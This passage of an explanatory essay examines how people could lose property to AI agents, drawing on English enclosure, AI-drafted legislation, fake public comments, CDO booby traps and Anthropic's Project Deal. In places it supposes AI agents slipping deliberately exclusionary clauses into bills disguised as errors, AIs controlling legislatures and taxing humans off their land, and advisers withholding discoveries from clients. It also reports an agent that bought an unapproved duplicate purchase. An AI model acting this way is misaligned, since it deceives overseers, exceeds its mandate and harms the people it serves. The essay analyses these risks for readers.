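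If output grows by a fraction g, a group ends up poorer whenever it keeps less than 1/(1 + g) of its former share. With a gain of 45 percent, smallholders could lose up to 31 percent of their share without becoming poorer. With a gain of 10 percent they could lose only 9 percent, and on Allen's early estimate they could lose nothing. The disputed size of the yield gain therefore strongly affects how cheaply the winners could have compensated the losers, but a large gain does not show that anyone did.

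However, the first writer overstated the case. Acts covered about a fifth of England, and if the ten Midland settlements are typical, many of the poor had few formal rights to lose. The reply has a bigger weakness when applied to AI, because people who lost land in England could still sell their labour, and growth eventually raised its value. People who lost their property to AI agents might find that nobody needed their labour either, so total output could grow for a century without any of it reaching their grandchildren.

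### AI in the making of law

Parliament was a legislature of landowners passing land law, which is about as complete as regulatory capture gets. An AI agent would have to gain its influence some other way, for instance by drafting bills, lobbying for them or manufacturing public support. There is now some evidence on drafting and on public comments. (AI companies also lobby over the rules for AI, but that is ordinary corporate lobbying and needs no AI to carry it out.)

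Drafting with AI has quickly become routine. McQue traces the practice from 2023 in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, when Congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written. Virginia's governor has since ordered every state agency to use an AI system to look for regulations to cut, aiming to remove a third of them. No rule requires a human to draft legislative text. Courts may provide a partial check. Former federal officials quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) warn that judges could overturn regulations made with AI.

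Congressional staff use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and the lawyers who check these drafts say that fixing them takes longer than writing them would have (Stan, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, 2026). Lobby groups also use these tools to write bills, according to *ChatGPT и Claude всё чаще пишут законопроекты для Конгресса США* (Mixnews, 2026), a Russian-language account of Politico's reporting. The House's drafting office had 61 lawyers in the last Congress. In the first 60 days of the current one, it received 5,623 requests, 72 percent more than two years earlier, though nobody has shown how much of that increase is due to AI. If the backlog grows, members may be tempted to submit AI drafts without sending them to the lawyers. Nobody has yet identified a wholly AI-written bill that reached a vote in either chamber.

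The errors are mostly clumsy, such as citations to the wrong section of the code. One is to define "state" in a bill as one of the fifty states, which can exclude the District of Columbia and Native American reservations from a federal programme. Nobody has found an AI that wrote such a clause on purpose. But an agent could use the same words to exclude them deliberately, and a tired lawyer who noticed would probably assume it was another mistake.

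The evidence on public comments is more troubling but less clear. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality in greater Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while a typical item draws fewer than ten. The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform. A public affairs consultant had hired CiviClick and later took credit for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive says AI did not write the letters.

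The agency then tried to find out whether the people named on the comments had sent them. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 people and five answered. Two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about theirs. The company's chief executive suggested that the three might have forgotten. With only five answers, the share of comments sent without the person's knowledge could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent, even if those five were typical. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written.

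It is also uncertain whether the comments decided the vote. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced it, and a single changed vote would have produced a tie. But the consultant points out that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules.

In a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named on comments against clean-air rules said they had never sent them. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate both Californian campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). By October, Bay Area regulators had recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported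 that Chevron had funded a group fighting the rules. In Ohio, officials have received many apparently fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

People directed all of these campaigns, and none of the campaigns took anybody's property. They show that officials can struggle to tell whether they are really hearing from the public. Parliament was stricter in one respect in the eighteenth century, because it wanted a signed list of the landowners in a parish and its committees could call witnesses.

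### Taxing people off their land

A more extreme, conjectural version of capture came up in the same debate about AI and property. No AI votes or sets taxes anywhere, but suppose AI agents come to dominate politics, with trillions of them doing nearly all the work alongside eight billion people whose labour nobody needs. They might tax land heavily, as the nineteenth-century economist Henry George proposed, or even tax raw materials. A flat that houses one person could hold several hundred racks of servers, and its owner would owe tax on what those servers could earn. Like the smallholder with a £240 bill, anyone who couldn't pay would have to sell.

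The reply was that people could benefit from growth without working if they owned other things, such as index funds, which own a slice of many companies, or scarce assets like gold. These would rise in value as the economy grew.

An example shows what each side needs to assume. A household owns land that would rent for $10,000 a year, pays an 80 percent tax on that rent, and has $500,000 in index funds paying 4 percent. Its income of $20,000 covers the $8,000 tax and $12,000 of other expenses. If demand from data centres multiplies the land's rent by 50, the tax becomes $400,000, and the household can stay only if its funds have grown about 21-fold. If they have also grown 50-fold, it stays and is rich. A household with no savings has to leave however much index funds have grown.

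Leaving would not necessarily ruin an owner. A buyer who wants a 4 percent return would pay $2.5 million for the fifth of the rent left after tax, ten times what the land was worth before any tax. But at a tax rate of 99 percent, the same land would sell for only $125,000, half its original value, even though its rent had risen 50-fold. The tax rate therefore matters more than the boom, and whoever controls the legislature chooses both the rate and what to tax. A yearly tax of 5 percent on financial assets, for example, would steadily shrink a fund that returned 4 percent. Index funds protect people from rising prices, but much less from a government that wants to take their assets.

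The sceptic expected AIs to form such a government, and compared the situation to that of retired people. The young could vote to take retired people's savings but don't, partly because they expect to grow old, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise. Only the difficulty of organising might restrain AIs, and very capable ones might organise easily. The optimist replied that groups that could gain by taking others' property sometimes refrain, because others could then take theirs. Agents that dislike risk or benefit from trade may prefer secure property for everyone, and human majorities do leave groups like the Amish alone. The sceptic asked how much AIs would dislike risk and gain from trade, and nobody has good evidence on either.

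### What enclosure cost and who could see it

Enclosure was expensive. At £12 an acre, enclosing 6.8 million acres would cost more than £80 million. The promoters had to pay many of the costs before they knew whether the bill would pass. Once it passed, everyone who held land in the parish shared the costs, including those who had voted against it, so the losers helped pay for their own dispossession. AI makes drafting and letter-writing much cheaper, but the main expenses were surveys, roads and fences.

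Enclosure was hard to miss, because a notice hung on the church door and surveyors walked the fields. But an owner with half a percent of the land could do little to stop it. In the Californian comment campaign, by contrast, exposure before the vote might well have changed the result, but the doubts became public only months afterwards.

On most estimates, enclosure did not reduce total market value. In the village example, the large owners gained 600 and the smallholders lost 150, a net gain of 450. Enclosure did destroy things that were harder to price, including villagers' say in how the village farmed and a source of fuel in a bad winter. The prospect of lost market value therefore did not deter the enclosers, but they still needed people to work the land, which gave them a reason for restraint that an AI might lack.

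## Securities whose flaws buyers cannot find

Unlike allotment and enclosure, selling complicated securities for more than they are worth doesn't require a legislature, only buyers who can't tell their value. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a bank that hides bad assets so well that no buyer could find them with a realistic amount of computing, even if every product is public and everyone uses the correct model of risk.

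### Derivatives, pools and lemons

A derivative is a contract whose payment depends on the price or performance of something else. For example, a seller might promise to pay a buyer $1 million if the Dow Jones share index is above 11,000 a year from now, and neither side needs to own any shares. If the index has a 60 percent chance of being above 11,000 then, the contract is worth about $600,000.

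A pooled security is a derivative that depends on many assets at once. Suppose a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million or, with a 10 percent chance, nothing. The pool should yield about $90 million. The bank can split it into a senior tranche, which gets the first $80 million, and a junior tranche, which gets whatever is left. Bankers call the result a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand, so a cautious pension fund might buy it. (In a recession defaults are not independent, which is one reason the real products did so badly in 2008.)

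Pooling also helps with the lemons problem, which George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000, but one in five is a worthless lemon and only the owner knows which. Buyers will pay at most $800 for a car picked at random. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain and nobody buys. Trade can resume if buyers value a good car at least $200 more than its owner does, for instance because the owner is moving abroad, and this $200 gap is called the lemon cost.

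Suppose the bank knows that 15 percent of its borrowers will default, but the buyer expects only 10 percent to. The whole pool is worth $5 million less than the buyer thinks, but the senior tranche is worth only about $150,000 less, because the junior tranche absorbs nearly all the extra losses. The bank can also show confidence in its mortgages by keeping the junior tranche. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that in a simple market with one large pool, this nearly eliminates the lemon cost.

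### Where to put the bad assets

Arora and colleagues changed one feature of DeMarzo's market. In their version, the bank has too many assets for one pool, so it sells many CDOs and chooses which assets go into each.

The bank's assets fall into N classes, such as home loans to people with similar credit scores in the same state. The bank sells M derivatives, each containing D assets from D different classes. Assets in a good class pay off half the time, and assets in a lemon class never do. Everyone knows that the number of lemon classes is between 0 and 2n, but only the bank knows which classes they are. In the simplest version, each derivative pays a fixed amount, or nothing if too many of its assets default.

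A pool of D good assets has D/2 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of √D/2. If a derivative fails only when defaults exceed that average by more than three standard deviations, one without lemons (assets certain to default) fails about once in a thousand times. With 10,000 assets, that margin is only 150 defaults. If the bank puts 600 lemons into the pool, expected defaults rise by 300, because half of the assets they replace would have defaulted anyway. That is twice the margin, so the derivative almost always fails, although 94 percent of its assets are good.

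The bank therefore gains by concentrating lemons in a few derivatives instead of spreading them evenly. It picks m derivatives and puts d lemons into each, where d is a small multiple of √D. Arora and colleagues call these m derivatives a booby trap.

A buyer can represent the derivatives as a bipartite graph, with a dot for each asset class in one row, a dot for each derivative in another, and a line between a class and a derivative if the derivative contains an asset from that class. If the bank filled its derivatives at random, the lines are spread fairly evenly. If it rigged them, some group of classes and some group of derivatives have unusually many lines between them. The buyer can see every line but doesn't know which groups to check, and finding them is a version of the hidden dense subgraph problem.

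### An example with 1,000 derivatives

Suppose there are 1,000 asset classes and 1,000 derivatives, each with 100 assets. A good asset pays $1 or nothing. Each derivative pays $35 unless more than 65 of its assets default. Fifty of the classes are lemons, so 5,000 assets are bad.

If the bank spreads the lemons at random, each derivative gets about five. Four or five of the 1,000 derivatives fail, and the buyers lose about $160 of the $35,000 they were promised. If the bank instead puts 40 lemons into each of 50 derivatives and scatters the rest, about 44 of those 50 fail, along with two or three others, and the buyers lose about $1,600. The bank keeps the difference because, when a derivative fails, the bank still collects on the assets in it that did pay.

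At this size, a buyer with a laptop could find the trap in seconds by counting the asset classes that each pair of derivatives has in common. Two trapped derivatives share about 36, compared with about 10 for two honest ones. This is much quicker than checking every possible set of 50 lemon classes, of which there are about 10⁸⁵.

The trap has to be thinner to go unnoticed. Arora and colleagues require (md²/n)² to be much smaller than MD²/N, because otherwise a buyer could notice the trap by counting small loops in the graph. In this example the left side is about 10 million and the right side is 10,000. To meet the condition, the bank could tamper with only one or two derivatives, which would hardly be worth the trouble. The danger grows with the size of the market. Arora and colleagues think most of the effects are significant once these quantities reach the thousands, but the example suggests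 that a bank might need a considerably bigger portfolio.

### The lemon cost

In this model, the lemon cost is the expected payout with no lemons, minus the expected payout with 2n lemon classes placed where they do the most harm:

Δ = E[payout | no lemons] − min E[payout | 2n lemon classes]

The main result compares an honest portfolio with the most harmful trap that known algorithms would miss. A real buyer can't distinguish the two portfolios and has to allow for the larger figure, whereas a buyer with unlimited computing power could rule out the trap and would face only the figure for the honest portfolio. The last two columns assume four asset classes for every derivative and 10,000 assets in each derivative, and all the figures ignore constant factors.

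| Product | Honest | Trapped | Honest, example | Trapped, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets sold unpooled | n | n | n | n |
| Derivative with a fixed payout | n·N/(M√D) | n√(N/M) | 0.04n | 2n |
| Senior tranche of an ordinary CDO | n·N/(MD) | n√(N/(MD)) | 0.0004n | 0.02n |

When payouts are fixed, hidden bad assets can cost buyers more than those assets were expected to yield, because one default past the threshold wipes out the whole payment. Pooling was meant to solve the lemons problem, but here it makes it worse. The problem is worse still for a CDO built from other fixed-payout CDOs. Its lemon cost is close to zero if the bank is honest and as high as N/4 if it isn't, about half the expected yield of the bank's entire holdings.

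Ordinary tranches are much safer. Each bad asset can cost the buyer no more than its own value, and in the example a trap costs only 2 percent of n. Since most real CDOs have tranches, the result matters less in practice. Arora and colleagues reply that real tranches behave somewhat like fixed payouts, because even a small loss can bring a rating downgrade, a sharp price drop and lawsuits.

### Whether the search is still hard

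Nobody has proved that finding the trap is hard. Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a trapped portfolio from a random one. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than a fixed power of the portfolio's size. Their version of this assumption is nearly the strongest that known algorithms allowed, and they note that better algorithms would reduce their estimates of the lemon cost.

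The assumption seems to have survived 2025 and 2026, although most of the recent evidence concerns related problems. The best-studied of these is the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a group of k points, all connected to one another, in a random network of v points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives faster ways to find cliques whose size is a fixed fraction of √v, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques that grow more slowly than √v. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, November 2026) builds an encryption scheme that relies partly on the problem being hard.

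The securities model hides a larger and sparser group than the planted clique problem does, so a proof that planted cliques are hard to find would not show that the flaws in these securities are too. Ghosal and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to derive a similar hidden-subgraph assumption, which cryptographers proposed in 2010, from the planted clique conjecture. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) studies hidden groups larger than √v, as in the securities model, and gives evidence that in some cases no polynomial-time algorithm can locate them. But a buyer only needs to detect that a portfolio has a hidden group to refuse it, and that may be easier than locating the group.

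In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved a different hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) explains. Disproving it would not make hidden subgraphs easy to find, because an algorithm can be much faster than trying everything and still be too slow to be practical. But *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) offers the hypothesis as one of several alternative grounds for thinking that a related problem is hard even to approximate. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, said in Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA* that the result does not threaten computer security, but that later work building on it might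 force people to strengthen encryption. Such work might also eventually expose booby traps in securities.

### Why an equally capable adviser may not help

Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the product takes much more work. With thousand-digit numbers, no existing computer could do it in a plausible amount of time. A seller could exploit this with a contrived contract that pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of a factor of a huge number. The seller, who chose the factors, would have a good idea what the contract is worth, but a buyer would have no idea, even if the buyer were Goldman Sachs.

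The booby trap works the same way. The bank needs no special skill to set it, since it only has to decide where its own lemons go. If the hardness assumption holds, the buyer's difficulty comes from the problem itself, so hiring a cleverer adviser doesn't remove it. An AI agent advising the buyer could be as capable as the one that designed the portfolio and still miss the trap. In ordinary bargaining, by contrast, a better negotiator should get you a better deal.

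An AI adviser could still help in other ways. The trap is hard to find only while the buyer doesn't know which classes are lemons. If the adviser investigated the borrowers and found that loans from one region were bad, it could count how many of them each derivative contained. The investigation might be expensive, but it would not require solving the subgraph problem. The adviser could also find a faster algorithm for that problem, but if it kept the algorithm secret, its client could avoid trapped derivatives and leave them for other buyers.

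### Suing the seller afterwards

Buyers learn more once borrowers start to default. In the simplest version of the model, every loan in a lemon class fails, so buyers can then identify the lemons. But suppose default rates are spread evenly between 20 and 80 percent for good classes, and between 50 and 80 percent for lemons. Lemons are still worse on average, at 65 percent against 50, but half of the good classes have default rates in the same range as the lemons. Arora and colleagues show that, in a slightly different version of the model, a trap that is hard to locate before the sale can remain hard to locate afterwards.

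A law that let buyers return bad derivatives, like the laws on defective cars, would therefore face a problem of proof. In *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, slides for a talk, Arora, Barak and colleagues say that a buyer seems to have no way to prove in court that the seller cheated. An honest seller also cannot easily prove that no trap exists.

A contract could instead impose a large fine if anyone ever finds a suspiciously dense group. But an honest bank fills its pools under many constraints and might create such a group by accident. A buyer who spotted it could keep quiet and claim the fine only if the assets performed badly.

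Banks' desire to protect their reputations is a weaker check on cheating when customers can't tell a dishonest bank from an unlucky one. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reputation can solve any lemons problem, but they quote Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to count on banks' self-interest.

### Designs that resist tampering

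The trap relies on a formula that adds up defaults, because a few times √D lemons are enough to shift a sum. Arora and colleagues propose a formula that is harder to shift, called a tree of majorities. It sorts the assets into groups of three and records whether most of each group paid. It then groups those results in threes and takes the majority again, repeating until one answer remains, which takes six rounds for 729 assets. A seller needs around 27 lemons to shift an ordinary sum of 729 assets noticeably, but around 64 to do the same to the tree. The trap therefore has to be denser, which makes it easier to find. Arora and colleagues call this only a proof of concept, and pension funds seem unlikely to ask for it.

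Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, found a more practical solution, in which a bank would have to use a published layout that fixes which slots go into which derivative. The bank could still choose which asset goes in which slot, but the layout would leave it no good place to concentrate lemons. Checking an arbitrary layout for dense groups may be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct layouts, called expander graphs, that provably have none. The buyer would only have to check that the bank used the published layout.

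Suppose each asset appears in 20 derivatives, and any small group of assets reaches at least 19 different derivatives per asset. Zuckerman's bound then limits the gain from rearranging lemons to about a tenth of what it could otherwise be. Unlike the original model, the proof allows defaults to rise together in a recession. But it requires each asset to appear in several derivatives, which is common for credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against default) but not for mortgages. Random layouts are less reliable, because a bank that generates them from the current time can keep generating them until it likes one. A regulator could require Zuckerman's layout, or honest banks could adopt it to attract buyers.

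### Complex products in real markets

Nobody has caught a bank using a computationally hidden trap, and the theory predicts that catching one would be difficult. The best-known allegation from the financial crisis involved a simpler kind of concealment. The shorter magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* recounts the US Securities and Exchange Commission's claim that Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against mortgages help choose the ones behind a derivative called Abacus. Two European banks that didn't know this lost almost $1 billion within months. Telling them about the investor's role would have exposed the problem without any difficult computation.

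The evidence on ordinary complexity is better. Structured products are investments whose return follows a formula, like the retired couple's note in the first section. In *Catering to investors through product complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2016) studied those that European banks sold to households, and measured their complexity by analysing the text of 55,000 formulas. Between 2002 and 2010 the products became more complex, and risky ones became more common. More complex products tended to advertise higher headline rates and carry more risk. As ordinary interest rates fell, the advertised rates fell less.

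A note's advertised rate can mislead. Suppose a savings account pays 2 percent and a note pays 8, but the note loses half its value if any of three share indices falls by more than 40 percent. If the chance of that is 12 percent, the note's expected return is 0.88 × 8 − 0.12 × 50, or about 1 percent. The buyer earns less on average than the savings account pays and risks losing half the investment.

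In an earlier draft, Célérier and Vallée (2015) reported that products with complex formulas more often put investors at risk of losing everything. Complex products, and those with high headline rates, were also more profitable for banks and performed worse afterwards. We would expect this if banks were selling lopsided contracts. But the sales period includes the 2008 crash, which would have hurt risky products even if banks had priced them fairly. Some buyers may also have understood the risk and wanted it.

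The people who sign for a complex product sometimes leave others to pay for it. *The Political Economy of Financial Innovation* (Pérignon and Vallée, 2016) uses transaction data on more than 2,700 French local governments to study structured loans, a new and risky kind of borrowing. Suppose a town takes out a €10 million loan that charges 2 percent for the first three years, instead of the usual 4.5. After that, the rate depends on an exchange rate. The town saves €750,000 before the next election. If the exchange rate then pushes the interest to 15 percent, the town pays €1.05 million a year more than it would on an ordinary loan.

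Governments that were deeply in debt or in politically contested areas were more likely to take out these loans, and they did so more often during election campaigns. The loans helped incumbents get re-elected and at first allowed them to keep taxes lower. When the loans went bad, politicians said they had not understood them. Pérignon and Vallée doubted this in a 2015 draft, because a failure to understand the loans would not explain why politicians took out more of them before elections.

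The buyers' inability to judge the product explains only part of the French case. Many mayors probably knew enough to see that the savings came first and the risk later. The taxpayers who bore the risk had never seen the contract. Even a brilliant AI adviser for each mayor might have changed little, because it would have worked for the mayor rather than the taxpayers.

### The case for complexity

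Complicated securities can give buyers something they want. A pension fund that can't safely hold individual mortgages may be well served by a senior tranche. Faculti's *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking* (2024) presents research by Claire Célérier, who also co-wrote the study of retail products. This research found that products whose payoff doesn't simply rise and fall with the market can encourage households to take more risk.

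This may be an improvement for households that keep everything in savings accounts. Suppose a family with €10,000 avoids shares because it fears a crash. A bank can put €9,057 into five-year deposits at 2 percent, which grow to €10,000, and spend most of the remaining €943 on options that pay if shares rise. The family gets part of the gain if shares rise and, unless the bank fails, gets its money back if they fall.

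The family probably has a good deal if the bank keeps €100 of the €943, but if the bank keeps €700, the family has paid a lot for very little chance of a gain. Both products could carry the same guarantee and similar advertising, and few families could work out the difference from the formula. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research in which even sophisticated banks' valuations of the same product differed by as much as 17 percent. Complexity makes an unfair price much easier to charge, though it is not by itself evidence of expropriation.

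### Losses that look like bad luck

Tampering with a portfolio costs the seller almost nothing. The bank has to assign its assets to portfolios anyway, and it already knows which are bad. In the first section's terms, C is close to zero, and p is small because a court would have little evidence. Retail products cost more to design and advertise, but the bank earns that back from each buyer without breaking any law.

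The trap is very hard to detect. Losses arrive months or years after the sale, when the bank has been paid and the mayor has been re-elected, and they look like bad luck. If someone buys 20 derivatives at random from the example above, the chance that at least one fails is about 9 percent with honest pooling and about 61 percent with the trap. A buyer who sees one fail can't be sure whether the pooling was honest. An investor who held all 1,000 would certainly notice 46 failures, but the bank could blame the economy, and in a recession that might be partly true.

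The suspicion that tampering creates can destroy far more value than the tampering itself, which mostly moves money from buyers to the seller. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a bank needs cash and values each dollar of its assets at 90 cents. If it can't sell anything, it loses 9 percent of what a lemon-free portfolio would be worth. Selling one ideal CDO cuts that loss to 1 percent. Selling many CDOs cuts it to 2.3 percent if buyers can rule out tampering, but only to 8.5 percent if they can't, which is worse than the 6.2 percent the bank would lose by selling the assets separately. Honest banks bear this loss too, because buyers can't tell them from dishonest ones. A single dishonest seller has little reason to care about the damage, since most of it falls on competitors.

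The comparison with AI agents is closer here than in the land cases, because nobody uses force and an AI agent could design such products today. But unlike English smallholders, the buyers in the model can protect themselves by refusing. A family that doesn't understand a note can leave its money in a savings account. French taxpayers didn't have that choice, because their mayors had already signed the contracts.

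## Project Deal: bargaining through unequal AI agents

A family that can't judge a structured note can still refuse to buy it, but people who let an AI agent bargain for them may never see the offer they should have refused. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, ran among its staff in December 2025. AI agents did all the bargaining, and some people had weaker agents than others without knowing it.

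### One market, run four times

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered for Project Deal. Each got $100 to spend and talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped their agents' instructions. The agents then listed goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack, an office messaging service, without asking their users to approve anything, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

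Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods. Participants didn't learn which market was real, or how the four differed, until they had answered a survey.

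### What a weaker agent cost

In the mixed markets, Opus users completed 2.07 more deals on average than Haiku users. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across different copies of the market. An Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These gaps were large enough to matter, since the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. They may partly reflect Opus agents finding better opportunities as well as haggling better.

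The price gap on one broken folding bicycle was $27, about ten times the average. An Opus agent asked $75 for it, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another copy of the market, a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Suppose the owner would have accepted anything over $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $70. The sale then creates $40 of gain at any price in between. The owner keeps $35 of it at $65 but only $8 at $38, which makes the cheaper sale a lopsided contract.

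The blogger dgallitelli, drawing on Anthropic's technical appendix, gives average prices for each pairing of agents in the mixed markets:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

These averages cover different goods, so a few expensive items can distort any row. The same-item comparison is more reliable. The second row looks like clear exploitation of Haiku buyers, but in the third row, Haiku sellers apparently did slightly better against Opus buyers than Opus sellers did.

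The deal counts also imply that a Haiku user made between four and five trades per market, so the price gap cost them only about $11.

### What people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

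The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. If one end of the scale meant that a deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, the ratings of someone who overpaid for a lamp and sold a jacket for too little would cancel out. People may also consider both $12 and $15 fair prices for a used lamp.

The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 35 percent of the time.

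That doesn't show that people were indifferent, because a sample of 28 can miss a large effect. The true share who would prefer their Opus results could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 78 percent. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even if 70 percent of people preferred Opus, a sample this small would fall short of that threshold nearly half the time.

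People's preference for one set of purchases also doesn't show whether they noticed a bad price. A person might rank the Haiku market higher because it got her a book she wanted, even if she overpaid for it. A better test would tell people that one of their agents was weaker and ask them to guess which. Project Deal found no sign that people noticed, but this doesn't show that they were unable to.

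### Telling the agent to bargain hard

Some participants told their agents to open with very low offers or to negotiate aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more to begin with. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive instructions didn't significantly help buyers or make items more likely to sell.

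Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books for employees in six offices. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Instructions may still have helped a little, as the agents with the toughest ones did slightly better, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

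*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, found nearly the opposite. Participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota, with prices between $18,000 and $22,000. Results varied a lot depending on who wrote the instructions, while better models made "not much of a difference", according to slides by Imas and colleagues.

The two findings may be compatible. In the Toyota study, people wrote a whole strategy, could test it as often as they liked, and earned a bonus if it worked. Project Deal's volunteers had a short chat, and telling a selling agent to "bargain hard" may add little to what it would do anyway. If so, people could lose money through poor instructions as well as poor models, and they might not notice either problem.

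### Other tests of unequal agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured the losses more directly. Their agents bargained over real electronics, vehicles and houses. When a weak model bought from a strong one, it paid 1 to 2 percent more than a strong buyer would have. Weak sellers got 7 to 14 percent less. Consumers mostly buy, so the smaller figure better indicates what they might lose, though 2 percent of a $30,000 car is still $600. Some weak buyers made worse mistakes, such as telling the seller their budget and then paying more than the list price. One small model exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases.

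Those models are old now, but newer ones also differ in skill. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), agents bargained over supply contracts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when the roles were reversed. The gap between different companies' models was less predictable. Alibaba's top model kept 27 percent of the gains when it sold to top models from OpenAI and Google, so buying a highly rated model doesn't guarantee a customer a good deal.

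People can also be the weaker side when they bargain with an AI agent. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated the price of a property with business students who had just taken a negotiation course, and it captured 60 percent of the gains. In a job negotiation with several terms to settle, the students got 54 percent, which was not significantly different from half. The property result suggests that a Haiku user in Project Deal, despite doing worse than an Opus user, might still have done better than someone haggling without an agent.

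Shopping tests show large differences between models even without haggling. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a test in which nine recent models chose Christmas presents from shelves that each included one obviously fake bargain. Claude Opus never bought the fake, but Claude Haiku bought it 60 percent of the time. More expensive models did not always do better, since OpenAI's cheapest model bought the fake less often than its mid-priced one.

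### How small losses add up

Agents are already starting to bargain for ordinary customers. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes Meta's agent Muse offering to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill. If people hand over many such tasks to agents, a small disadvantage in each could matter.

If a household spends $20,000 a year on things with negotiable prices, such as rent, repairs and insurance, and its agent overpays by 2 percent, the household loses $400 a year. Investing $400 a year at 4 percent would give it about $22,000 after 30 years. That is a significant loss, but it wouldn't ruin the household. A firm that gained $400 a year from each of a million such customers would make $400 million a year.

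Losses compound when people repeatedly trade the same wealth. If each trade costs a fraction ℓ of what they have, they keep a fraction (1 − ℓ)ⁿ of their original wealth after n trades. At a 2 percent loss per trade, about half is gone after 35 trades. At 12 percent, roughly Project Deal's buyer gap relative to the average price, about half is gone after six. Few people sell everything they own that often, and a stock exchange leaves much less room for haggling than a market in used bicycles. The calculation matters more when an agent has permission to keep trading its user's assets.

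Ordinary price differences make these losses hard to spot. If prices for similar goods vary with standard deviation σ and an agent overpays by δ on each purchase, the buyer needs about (2σ/δ)² purchases to distinguish the loss from bad luck. With a 2 percent loss and a 15 percent standard deviation, that is 225 purchases, and the buyer would need to know the going rate for each. A firm that makes 10,000 sales a day could measure the same loss within an hour. Anthropic needed 782 deals across four copies of the same market to estimate the gap in Project Deal.

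### When competition or a better agent helps

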